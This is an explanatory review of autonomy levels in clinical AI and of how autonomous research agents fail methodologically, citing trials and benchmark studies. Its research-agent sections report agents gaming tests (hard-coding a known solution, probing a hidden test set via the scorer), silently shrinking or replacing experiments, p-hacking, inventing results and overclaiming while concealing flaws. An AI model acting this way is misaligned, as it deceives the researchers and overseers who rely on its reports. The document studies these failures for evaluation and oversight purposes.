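L3 is the main dividing line in this framework because at that level the system begins to act on the patient or the clinic's workflow instead of only advising. Up to L2, a clinician approves every output before anything happens. At L3, the clinician approves the task in advance, and the system must stop at checkpoints before irreversible steps. At L4, approval is needed only at set checkpoints or for exceptions, and at L5, people review the work afterwards.

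Shujaat also ties each permission to a "clinical operating domain", similar to the operational design domain for vehicles. The clinical domain covers the type of patient, the procedure, the equipment and how long the effects remain reversible. Planning the stages of an orthodontic treatment and drilling into bone could be at the same autonomy level but carry very different risks, because a dentist can revise the plan but can't undo the drilling. The framework is one author's proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different people using it would assign the same levels.

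In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of research on robots that work with clinicians, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also describe autonomy as bounded and specific to a task. They expect clinicians to choose the appropriate level of autonomy, which is easier if a product has a separate setting for each task.

### IDx-DR and diagnosis without a specialist

In April 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR. It screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness but often has no early symptoms. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software produces a result without a doctor first interpreting the photographs. It either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, gives a negative result and recommends another screening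 in 12 months, or reports that the photographs are inadequate.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Trained photographers also took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the participants' retinas, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. This was a strong external check because the reading centre had better images than the software, and the software did not influence the grades.

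The team set targets in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease that it clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and it produced a result for 96.1% of participants. About 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. Among 1,000 similar people, the system would therefore miss about 30 who needed a specialist and refer about 70 who did not.

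False alarms receive more human review than missed cases. A specialist examines everyone the system refers and will discover most of the false alarms, but nobody examines the patients with negative results until their next screening. That delay is easier to accept for a disease that usually progresses slowly than for a stroke.

The system's authority is narrow. It covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It does not look for other eye diseases or choose a treatment. Under the AMA's classification, it is autonomous, probably at level I, because someone at the clinic still has to arrange the referral. US billing codes for retinal photographs differ depending on whether clinical staff, a doctor or software analyses them.

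When an autonomous system makes the diagnosis, liability shifts toward its developer. In 2019 the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry insurance. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as authorised. Clinicians remain responsible for their own part, such as following up a referral, though a court could still divide liability differently. This arrangement is sensible because a primary care doctor without the training to read retinal photographs could not catch the system's misdiagnoses.

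### MASAI and the number of readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden, used AI to decide how much human review each case received. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists to keep this up. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial reserved the second reading for the highest-risk scans.

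The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then saw marks on the areas the software flagged as suspicious. They were to recall women for further tests if their risk was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist made every recall decision, and only those with more than two years of experience could read alone.

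The cut-off had evidence behind it. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. Lång and colleagues also scheduled a safety analysis after about 80,000 women had joined, and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only three cancers per 1,000 women or fewer. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for double reading. In the AI group, most of the cancers were in the small share of examinations that two people read:

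| Risk score | Radiologists | Women screened | Cancers found | Examinations read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The full trial included almost 106,000 women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that AI-supported screening detected 338 cancers and standard screening 262, in groups of nearly equal size. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692, or about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. The false-positive rate was nearly the same in both groups.

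These figures cannot show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the team followed the women for at least two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The team had decided in advance to accept the new method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method met the criterion.

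Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93. The counts are correct, but the confidence interval also allows for no difference or a slight increase with AI. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

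MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct human attention without making the outcome worse. It does not isolate the effect of removing the second reader, because the AI group also had the risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall high-risk women. The marks may have helped radiologists find extra cancers, making up for some that a second reader would have caught. The results also come from one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists.

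Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the radiologists the scores. They expected the scores to make readers more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones, so they were trying to use automation bias. They saw no sign of harm, but warned that readers might come to rely too heavily on the software.

The MASAI software is hard to place in the AMA's classes. As a tool for marking scans, it is augmentative, because a radiologist interprets every image. But no person approves its decision that a scan needs only one reader. If each task is given its own level of autonomy, as Shujaat recommends, the software can have low autonomy in diagnosis and high autonomy in allocating review.

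### Applying these rules to research

None of these schemes specifies how much review to add as autonomy increases. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that existing frameworks for clinical AI in general also do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful. Its literature review was selective, so it may have missed an exception.

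Shujaat's framework, published a day later, comes fairly close by naming a type of oversight for each level, but it does not specify how many cases people should check or how thoroughly. Yang and colleagues call for autonomy thresholds, escalation rules and minimum conditions for human control, but do not propose values for them. MASAI has exact values, but only for a single task, and showing that they were safe took a trial with more than 100,000 women.

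FDA's condition on independent review is probably the easiest rule to transfer to research agents. It combines disclosure with the reviewer's time and expertise. The output file in the fly study would fail this condition because a reviewer could find the agent's mistake only in the trace.

But a trace can be far longer than the basis for a drug recommendation. FDA's examples involve a few inputs and a set of studies that a clinician can read, while an agent's paper may depend on thousands of choices. Checking every choice could take longer than repeating the work. FDA recommends giving the most decision-relevant information first to avoid overload, and a research agent would need to do the same. Somebody other than the agent should decide what is relevant, because the agent could otherwise leave out its own mistakes.

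Classifying each task separately also suits research. An agent could be allowed to run a standard analysis alone but need approval to change the hypothesis. Checkpoints before irreversible steps also apply to research, where such steps include using up a rare sample, publishing a result and, less obviously, looking at test data, which can then no longer serve as an external check.

The clinical cases depend on well-defined tasks, which open-ended research often lacks. IDx-DR chooses between three outputs, and a reading centre could establish the right answer for each patient. Some parts of research are similar, such as labelling when a fly's leg touches the ground. But an agent that proposes a new explanation for the flies' behaviour does not choose from a fixed list, and there may be no better measurement to check its answer against. Even in the A-Lab's narrower task of identifying a compound,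 specialists disagreed about what the measurements showed.

The harm from an error is also harder to estimate in research. The MASAI team could agree on a 20% margin because doctors know roughly how common interval cancers are and what they do to patients. A false result in an exploratory analysis might waste an afternoon, but the same result could cause serious harm if someone later used it to design a drug trial. When a manufacturer declares several uses for a product, IMDRF applies the highest category that any of them falls into. Researchers often can't declare all the uses of a finding in advance, and assuming the most harmful use would put almost every general-purpose research agent in the top category.

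The largest difference between breast cancer screening and research may be follow-up. A missed cancer is usually diagnosed later, so the Swedish team could count the misses. A wrong scientific conclusion may stay in the literature for years without anyone testing it, so a low number of known errors could mean either that the agent works well or that few people have checked. An organisation could compensate by fully reviewing a random sample of low-risk outputs. It could then estimate how many problems its lighter review misses, but only those that full review can detect.

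A risk score for research would need similar evidence. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for over 10,000 cancers, and other researchers had measured how many cancers occurred at each score. In most fields, there is no comparable record for a research agent's confidence in its own conclusions. Until there is, a high confidence score is a weak reason to remove a second reviewer.

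## How research agents' methods fail, stage by stage

Methodological failures like those in the fly study and the A-Lab can occur at any stage of research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whole studies for such failures. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 research tasks and the complete records of eight agents attempting each one.

The 100 tasks come from published papers in seven fields, including biology, geophysics and medicine. Seventy are open-ended and start from an unresolved question, while the other thirty have a numerical score for the agent to improve. Each agent works without human help through planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and a review of its own report. Six of the eight agents use Anthropic's Claude Code software with different models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent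 attempts every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging about 92 steps.

### How to read the failure rates

Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data files, and sorted the faults they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge then checked all 800 runs for these patterns and recorded 12,712 hits, an average of about 16 different patterns per run.

Fei and colleagues report both rates and shares. A rate is the percentage of runs that had a given pattern, and a share is the percentage of all hits that belong to a group of patterns. Engineering faults, such as crashes and corrupted files, have a share of only 7.9% because the runs had so many other failures. But execution errors or unstable calculations affected 25.8% of runs, and 25.1% delivered broken scripts or corrupted files.

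For most stages, the table gives rates for the two most common patterns. One run can have several patterns, so the rates do not add up to 100%.

| Stage | Failure | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The chosen measure does not reflect the question | 68.1% |
| Planning | The experiment does not test the hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Literature search | The search misses important sources | 54.9% |
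| Execution | The code differs from the described method | 72.1% |
| Execution | The test is circular or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Analysis | The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| Analysis | The conclusion ignores counterevidence that the agent noted | 60.8% |
| Writing | The report overclaims and conceals negative results | 78.1% |
| Writing | The report omits a critical limitation | 62.2% |
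| Self-review | The agent finds a severe flaw but does not correct it | 82.5% |
| Self-review | The agent misses a fatal flaw | 62.8% |

On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts had not marked about 15% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge missed about 19% of the failures they had marked. The judge was also told to list 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, and an automatic check sent back reports that listed too few. This requirement could inflate every rate in the table. Because the experts worked from the same rubric, their agreement with the judge may not reveal the inflation. The requirement is less likely to explain the low share of engineering faults, since the judge normally had to list at least ten issues for the execution stage, more than for any other stage.

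### From question to design

An agent can choose a hypothesis that is almost impossible to disprove. In one run in AutoResearchEval, the agent claimed that the combination of three research topics was an emerging field rather than an established one. By its own criterion, the claim would be wrong only if more than half the papers in its collection covered all three topics. Its search had found all three in about 0.67% of them.

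In 33.9% of runs, agents retrieved relevant knowledge but did not apply it to the design. One agent found the paper its task was based on, called the paper's design "replicable" and then measured something else. It still received full marks because its conclusion happened to agree in direction with the paper's.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested experimental design more directly. It gave agents research questions from 30 published studies of language models, withheld the original designs and conclusions, and compared the agents' claims with the published findings. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong claims and missed findings. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7. Most runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the kinds of error are informative. Most errors arose in planning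 the research or drawing conclusions, rather than in writing or running code.

One of the tasks concerned racial bias in a language model's medical predictions. The original researchers removed every racial indicator from a set of clinical notes, then added a single race label and changed nothing else. All four agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, so they could not isolate the label's effect. Two scored zero on this task, and none scored above 34.2. Ding and colleagues describe the same gap in their survey, saying research agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check that the conditions differed only in the variable under test.

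Results also varied widely between attempts. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is possible only if two attempts were perfect and one scored zero. One good attempt is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, even on the same task.

In machine learning, design includes choosing benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. A system could make its method look better by choosing easy ones. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this and three other suspected faults: using test data during training, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results by their test scores.

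Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples.

For the benchmark test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to pick four. The AI Scientist v2 showed the suspected fault when it was given the best previous score on each dataset, with 47% of its choices coming from the easiest group, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory did not favour easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which is an equally poor reason for choosing them.

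### Running the experiment

In 72.1% of AutoResearchEval runs, the code did not match the described method. Such a mismatch can be hard to spot in a technical field. One report on gravitational waves claimed to use advanced calculations from the literature, but the code contained a simpler formula that the agent had written itself, and the headline result depended on it.

Simulations can be circular in a similar way. One agent compared private buyers with cooperatives in a model of 400 farmers. It chose a payment reliability of 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, then reported a gap between them as a finding. The code and statistics were sound, but the result followed from the agent's assumptions.

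Another agent achieved a nearly perfect score without doing the research. Its task was to learn from examples how to solve several differential equations, and it was scored on its error on unseen examples. For one equation, the README file explaining the task included the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent checked that this formula satisfied the boundary conditions, then submitted a program that calculated sin(πx) at each test point, without fitting a model or reading the training data.

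The agent did this openly, citing the README in its log and noting that the reference solution is exactly this formula. On a second equation, it put the known starting condition into an established formula, again without using the data. The mathematics was correct, but the purpose was to test whether a method could learn the solutions from data, and the submission provided no evidence about that. Fei and colleagues marked the run as invalid. As in the fly study, the external check tested only whether the numbers were right.

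Luo and colleagues looked for a more familiar form of cheating, in which a system trains on the test data. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs each, Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once and The AI Scientist v2 five times, including three scores of 100%. The systems had evaluated their methods on part of the dataset, or on easier data they had generated themselves, rather than training on the test data. This still made the reported scores misleading, and the systems' papers sometimes failed to disclose it.

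Newer agents have exploited test scores directly. One agent in AutoResearchEval called the scoring service 128 times to find the settings with the highest accuracy on the hidden test data. Fei and colleagues found this or another form of test-data leakage in 10.1% of runs. Only 30 of the 100 tasks had a score to exploit, so the rate on those tasks was probably higher.

When an experiment is slow or fails to run, agents may change it without saying so. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 attempts to reproduce published machine-learning methods. The programs ran reliably in 93% of cases, but only 13 attempts (43.3%) had none of the faults the audit looked for. Sixteen were incomplete, six (20%) silently reduced settings such as the number of training rounds, and five replaced the core method. In one of those five, the component meant to generate answers did not compile,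 so the agent substituted a program that looked up matching text and reached the expected scores without any training.

Some attempts had several of these faults. In four, the experiment was so small that its result reversed the original finding, and a reader could easily mistake that for a failed replication. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and Yu and colleagues designed both the auditing system and its categories.

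*Into the Unknown* (2026) suggests that more time and computing power are not enough to stop agents from changing the research they were asked to do. It describes 105 submissions from nine agents that had detailed instructions, substantial computing power, no time limit and up to five retries. Every submission was incomplete or fell below the standard a scientist had set. Manual inspection of 64 records showed that some agents ran fewer experiments, chose an easier comparison or narrowed the objective without permission.

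Engineering may matter more in large projects than AutoResearchEval suggests. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) identifies five failure modes in two working systems, including fragile infrastructure and decaying agent memory. Fei and colleagues gave their agents a prepared computing environment and about four hours per task, so some problems of longer projects had little chance to appear.

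### Choosing and interpreting results

Fei and colleagues found that agents treated their own errors as discoveries in 52.4% of runs. One agent rebuilt a program that estimates the time of day from gene activity. Its version gave almost the same answer for every sample and did no better than chance, which suggests that the code was broken. The agent instead presented the nearly identical answers as an insight into how the original program works.

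Statistical mistakes were about as common, at 51.9%. One agent reported a perfect negative correlation between two providers of company ratings, but the providers had only two companies in common, and two points always lie on a straight line.

An agent can also produce a misleading result by running many reasonable analyses and reporting the most favourable. Luo and colleagues tested two versions of this problem. In the first, they gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 two equally valid measures of accuracy and mislabelled the test data so that one measure looked worse. They found no sign that either system deliberately chose the more favourable measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs.

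Selection by test score was the clearest of the four faults. Good practice is to choose between methods using separate validation data and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from a project, which ranked in the same order on every score, then reversed the order of the test scores alone. A system that chose by validation scores would have kept its original choice.

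The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal. After the reversal, when that experiment had the best test score, the system chose it in 49% of 200 trials. Agent Laboratory chose the same experiment 10% of the time, up from 1%, and chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

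Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old. More recent evidence suggests that agents can recognise selective reporting as wrong but do not consistently avoid it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes frontier agents that refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. (P-hacking is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.) An agent that refuses to select results in a safety test may still do so in a real project.

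### Writing the report

Fei and colleagues found that in 78.1% of runs, the agent exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results or failed attempts. One agent reported a "9.8× improvement" in detecting objects in images. The detection score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, but a usable detector needs a score well above 0.5, so neither version worked.

Some claims had no basis in the agent's files. One report gave the energy use of a trimmed neural network as about 596 picojoules, but the data file recorded 1,191, the same as for the untrimmed network. The agent had assumed that trimming half the network would halve its energy use. In 60.5% of runs, the report contained claims that the judge could not trace to code or logs.

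Invented results were less common, appearing in 15.6% of runs, and the rate varied widely by model. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes these inventions from misattribution, where a paper reports a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the logs for a number can expose an invented result, but misattribution needs a different check because the number does appear in the logs.

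Estimates of how often papers and code disagree also depend on how people check. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which used checks that did not run the code, reports at least one inconsistency in 28 of 96 agent-written repositories (29%). This is far below the 72.1% in AutoResearchEval, although the agents, tasks and definitions differed too. The most common problem was again code that did not match the described method, followed by leakage of test data. In eight repositories, the code reproduced the reported numbers but did not support the paper's claims, so reproducing a paper's numbers is not enough to verify its claims.

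### Reviewing its own work

In 82.5% of AutoResearchEval runs, the agent identified a severe flaw while reviewing its own report but delivered the work without correcting it. This was the most common failure pattern.

In a study of energy demand for heating and cooling, the agent reported that a simple, interpretable model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had learned so little that its predictions were barely better than always guessing the average. The agent noticed this and wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison with little effort, but it did neither, and the 22.4% stayed in the abstract.

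The instructions probably contributed to the high rate. For open-ended tasks, the agent had to add a sceptical review naming the weakest point in its argument. It also had to hedge its conclusion if the evidence was weak, but the instructions did not explicitly require it to repair the flaw or repeat the experiment. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in labels that require judging the agent's reasoning, including this one, than in labels based on a direct comparison of files.

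*Into the Unknown* suggests that software could refuse to accept a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but this would help only with flaws the agent finds. One agent miscalculated a study's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, as 23% when the standard method gives roughly 8–14%. Its review called this calculation the paper's strongest contribution. *Into the Unknown* also describes agents that treated limited checks as proof that they had met much broader requirements.

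### Human researchers and newer models

Human papers also contain overclaims and selective reporting, and nobody has given human researchers the AutoResearchEval tasks with the same time limit and judge. We therefore can't tell from the agents' rates whether they do worse than humans.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) partly compares AI agents with human researchers. In an earlier study, 42 human teams analysed the same immigration dataset, and their estimates differed along ideological lines. AI agents assigned different personas reproduced 72% of that gap. Human researchers also analyse data selectively, but agents make this much easier.

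On PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a subset where human researchers scored 41%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). PaperBench measures how much of the replication succeeded, so the scores do not show whether the agent or the humans made more methodological mistakes.

Newer models have since replaced those in AutoResearchEval. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was already newer than Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models it assessed. Differences between the eight agents suggest which failures might decline. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest hits, about 14 per run compared with 18 for Qwen3.7-max, and it rarely invented results. But it overclaimed in 86 of its 100 runs, more than the average agent.

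Fei and colleagues expect unsupported claims to persist in stronger models. They argue that an agent already has its report and the files that contradict it, and lacks only a requirement to compare them. This is plausible, but they did not test whether adding such a requirement would solve the problem.

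## Which dimensions of autonomy predict methodological failure

The failure rates in AutoResearchEval can't show how much autonomy contributes to failure, because autonomy hardly varied. All eight agents worked alone from the question to the report.

A dimension of autonomy predicts methodological failure if changing it, with the same model and tasks, changes how often conclusions lack support. In the fly laboratory, for example, one agent could analyse the same videos many times. In half of the runs a researcher would decide whether the result was sound, and in the other half the agent would decide. Experts who did not know which runs were which would read the traces and count the failures.

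Such experiments need many runs. If half of an agent's studies failed, reliably detecting a drop in the failure rate to 40% would take nearly 400 runs in each condition. The dimensions may also interact, and testing the five other than disclosure at two settings each gives 32 combinations. No study so far appears to have tested all the dimensions this way. A few vary one dimension, but they mostly measure how well the agent scored, and an unsound method can still produce a high score.

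Comparing existing systems is a poor way to find out which dimensions of autonomy predict methodological failure. People probably give more autonomy to models they trust and to tasks with easy checks, so highly autonomous systems could fail less often for reasons unrelated to autonomy. The labels are also unreliable. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, the two coders disagreed about the autonomy level of half the systems they both labelled. They agreed on how developers had checked novelty for 60% of the systems, and on whether developers had disclosed how they selected results for the same share. Random labelling errors usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

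### Judgment

Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems, 20 of which release their code. Only nine release the seeds or traces a reviewer would need to reproduce a run, and only nine report any check that their results are new. People can contribute at some point in 21 of the systems, but often only by supplying a topic or template at the start.

Nine of the systems feed their results back into the next step. In seven, an internal score or similar signal drives the loop, and for one the released material contains no evidence of the feedback its developers describe. Only CAMEO, which predates language-model agents, had an external check driving the loop. ChatBattery ended with a laboratory synthesis of its final candidate, but Ding and colleagues did not count this because the laboratory had not guided the earlier steps. The survey doesn't measure how often these systems were wrong,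 but it suggests that in most of them, little besides the system's own score would expose a wrong judgment.

More direct evidence comes from Kosmos, a system that analyses data and reads literature for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from the system's reports. They found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. The same system produced all three kinds with the same autonomy, so differences in system or autonomy can't explain the gap. Interpretation may simply be harder, for people as well. The percentages imply that only 19 statements were interpretive, so the true accuracy for that kind could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%.

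Newer models still seem weaker at judgment than at tasks with a clear score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the tests run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design evaluations for METR in one new task, and the staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

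Mathematics is the clearest contrast, because a proof checker can check correctness in place of a human reviewer. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the fewest operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. The result has a machine-checked proof in Lean, as Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026). Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so nobody has to review the AI's reasoning line by line, however autonomously it worked. Somebody should still confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result.

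*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If an agent interprets a biomedical dataset on its own, a test that could contradict it may take months. The risk therefore seems to come far more from the lack of a prompt external check than from autonomous judgment itself.

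### Initiative

An agent that chooses its own problem might choose one that is trivial or impossible to test. Comparing open-ended tasks with tasks that have a numerical target could reveal this effect. AutoResearchEval contains 70 open-ended tasks and 30 with a numerical target, but Fei and colleagues deliberately do not compare the two groups.

Even a large difference in failure rates between the target-based and open-ended tasks would be weak evidence about the effect of initiative, because the groups differ in too many other ways. Only certain kinds of research have a computable target, so all 30 target-based tasks make an incremental advance, correct a method or extend work to new conditions. Tasks that explain a mechanism, reconcile conflicting findings or overturn a consensus are all open-ended. The target-based tasks also come from fewer fields and include older papers. Initiative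 itself is similar in both groups, since the agent receives a problem and chooses its own method.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of small language models. In 30 runs the agent started from an idea written by an experienced researcher, and in another 30 it chose its own direction. Both sets of runs used the same model and the same seven faults, and their scores were roughly equal.

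*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that a team of nine agents progressed much faster when each started with a distinct, loosely described direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human directions, but it did not help. The projects used different problems and models, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both measured progress with a score, which leaves open whether human direction makes the conclusions better supported.

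Initiative also includes choosing the next experiment, and the newest evidence on this favours agents. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. At least two of 24 experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that agents generally choose experiments poorly.

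The result depends partly on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, which puts the model at a disadvantage in this comparison.

An agent can evidently be good at choosing what to try but worse at judging whether it worked. In the transcripts, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

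TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether agents can find one worth solving. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the high ratings did not hold up when a follow-up study carried out such ideas. Both studies used models that are now old. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose small experiments based on a recent paper and then ran every proposal. It reports that agents still do less well at judging their own proposals. It also cites a METR assessment that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas at four leading AI companies. Full initiative is therefore still rare in practice, and there are few failures to learn from.

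### Many analysts, one question

An agent still has a lot of discretion when a human chooses the research question. In "many-analyst" studies, separate teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In a well-known example, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence that football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, and the other nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this exercise with AI agents, using the football data and two other datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left data cleaning, control variables and the statistical model to the agents. A separate AI auditor read each trace and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It passed 67% of the 4,946 runs. The runs that passed still disagreed, sometimes about the direction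 of the effect.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the models, data and autonomy the same. This makes their study one of the few real experiments on methodological failure, although it tests framing instead of autonomy:

| Instruction about the hypothesis | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|
| Implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Plausible | 22% |
| Look for support within conventional practice | 53% |
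| Search hard for support, including by p-hacking | 57% |

Telling an agent what to look for more than doubled the rejections, while telling it what to expect made almost no difference. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The instructions also shifted the results of runs that passed the audit. A person who keeps the initiative can therefore make an agent's work less reliable, and a reviewer needs to see the prompt as well as the code.

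A second AI does not necessarily settle such disagreements. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. For the hypothesis about trading volume, whether the agents counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in their estimates. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it, largely because the agents imitated those reports. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work is weak evidence that they are right.

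### Run length

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that nobody notices. If each step has a probability *e* of introducing an undetected error, and the steps are independent, then the probability of at least one such error in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each step independently has a 2% chance of error, a 30-step run has a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, chance of containing at least one error. Runs in AutoResearchEval averaged about 92 steps, which would raise the chance to 84%. Keeping it below 5% over 92 steps would require an error rate of about one in 1,800 steps. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the rate for research agents.

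The rate *e* depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. Suppose an agent makes an error in 4% of its steps and a reviewer catches half of the errors, so *e* is 2%. If the reviewer stops checking, *e* doubles to 4%, and the probability of at least one undetected error over 30 steps rises from 45% to 71%.

The formula counts harmless errors along with fatal ones, so the probability of a wrong conclusion may be much lower than the result. It also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. For example, an agent might make errors in 20% of its steps on the one project in ten that suits it badly, and none elsewhere. Its average error rate would still be 2%, but only about 10% of 30-step projects would contain an error. Those projects would contain several errors, usually starting early, so a check after the first few steps would be worth more than the formula implies.

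METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence that failures cluster on particular tasks. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

The page's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run without review. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of failing a task that would take a person eight hours, and it may finish that task much faster than the person would.

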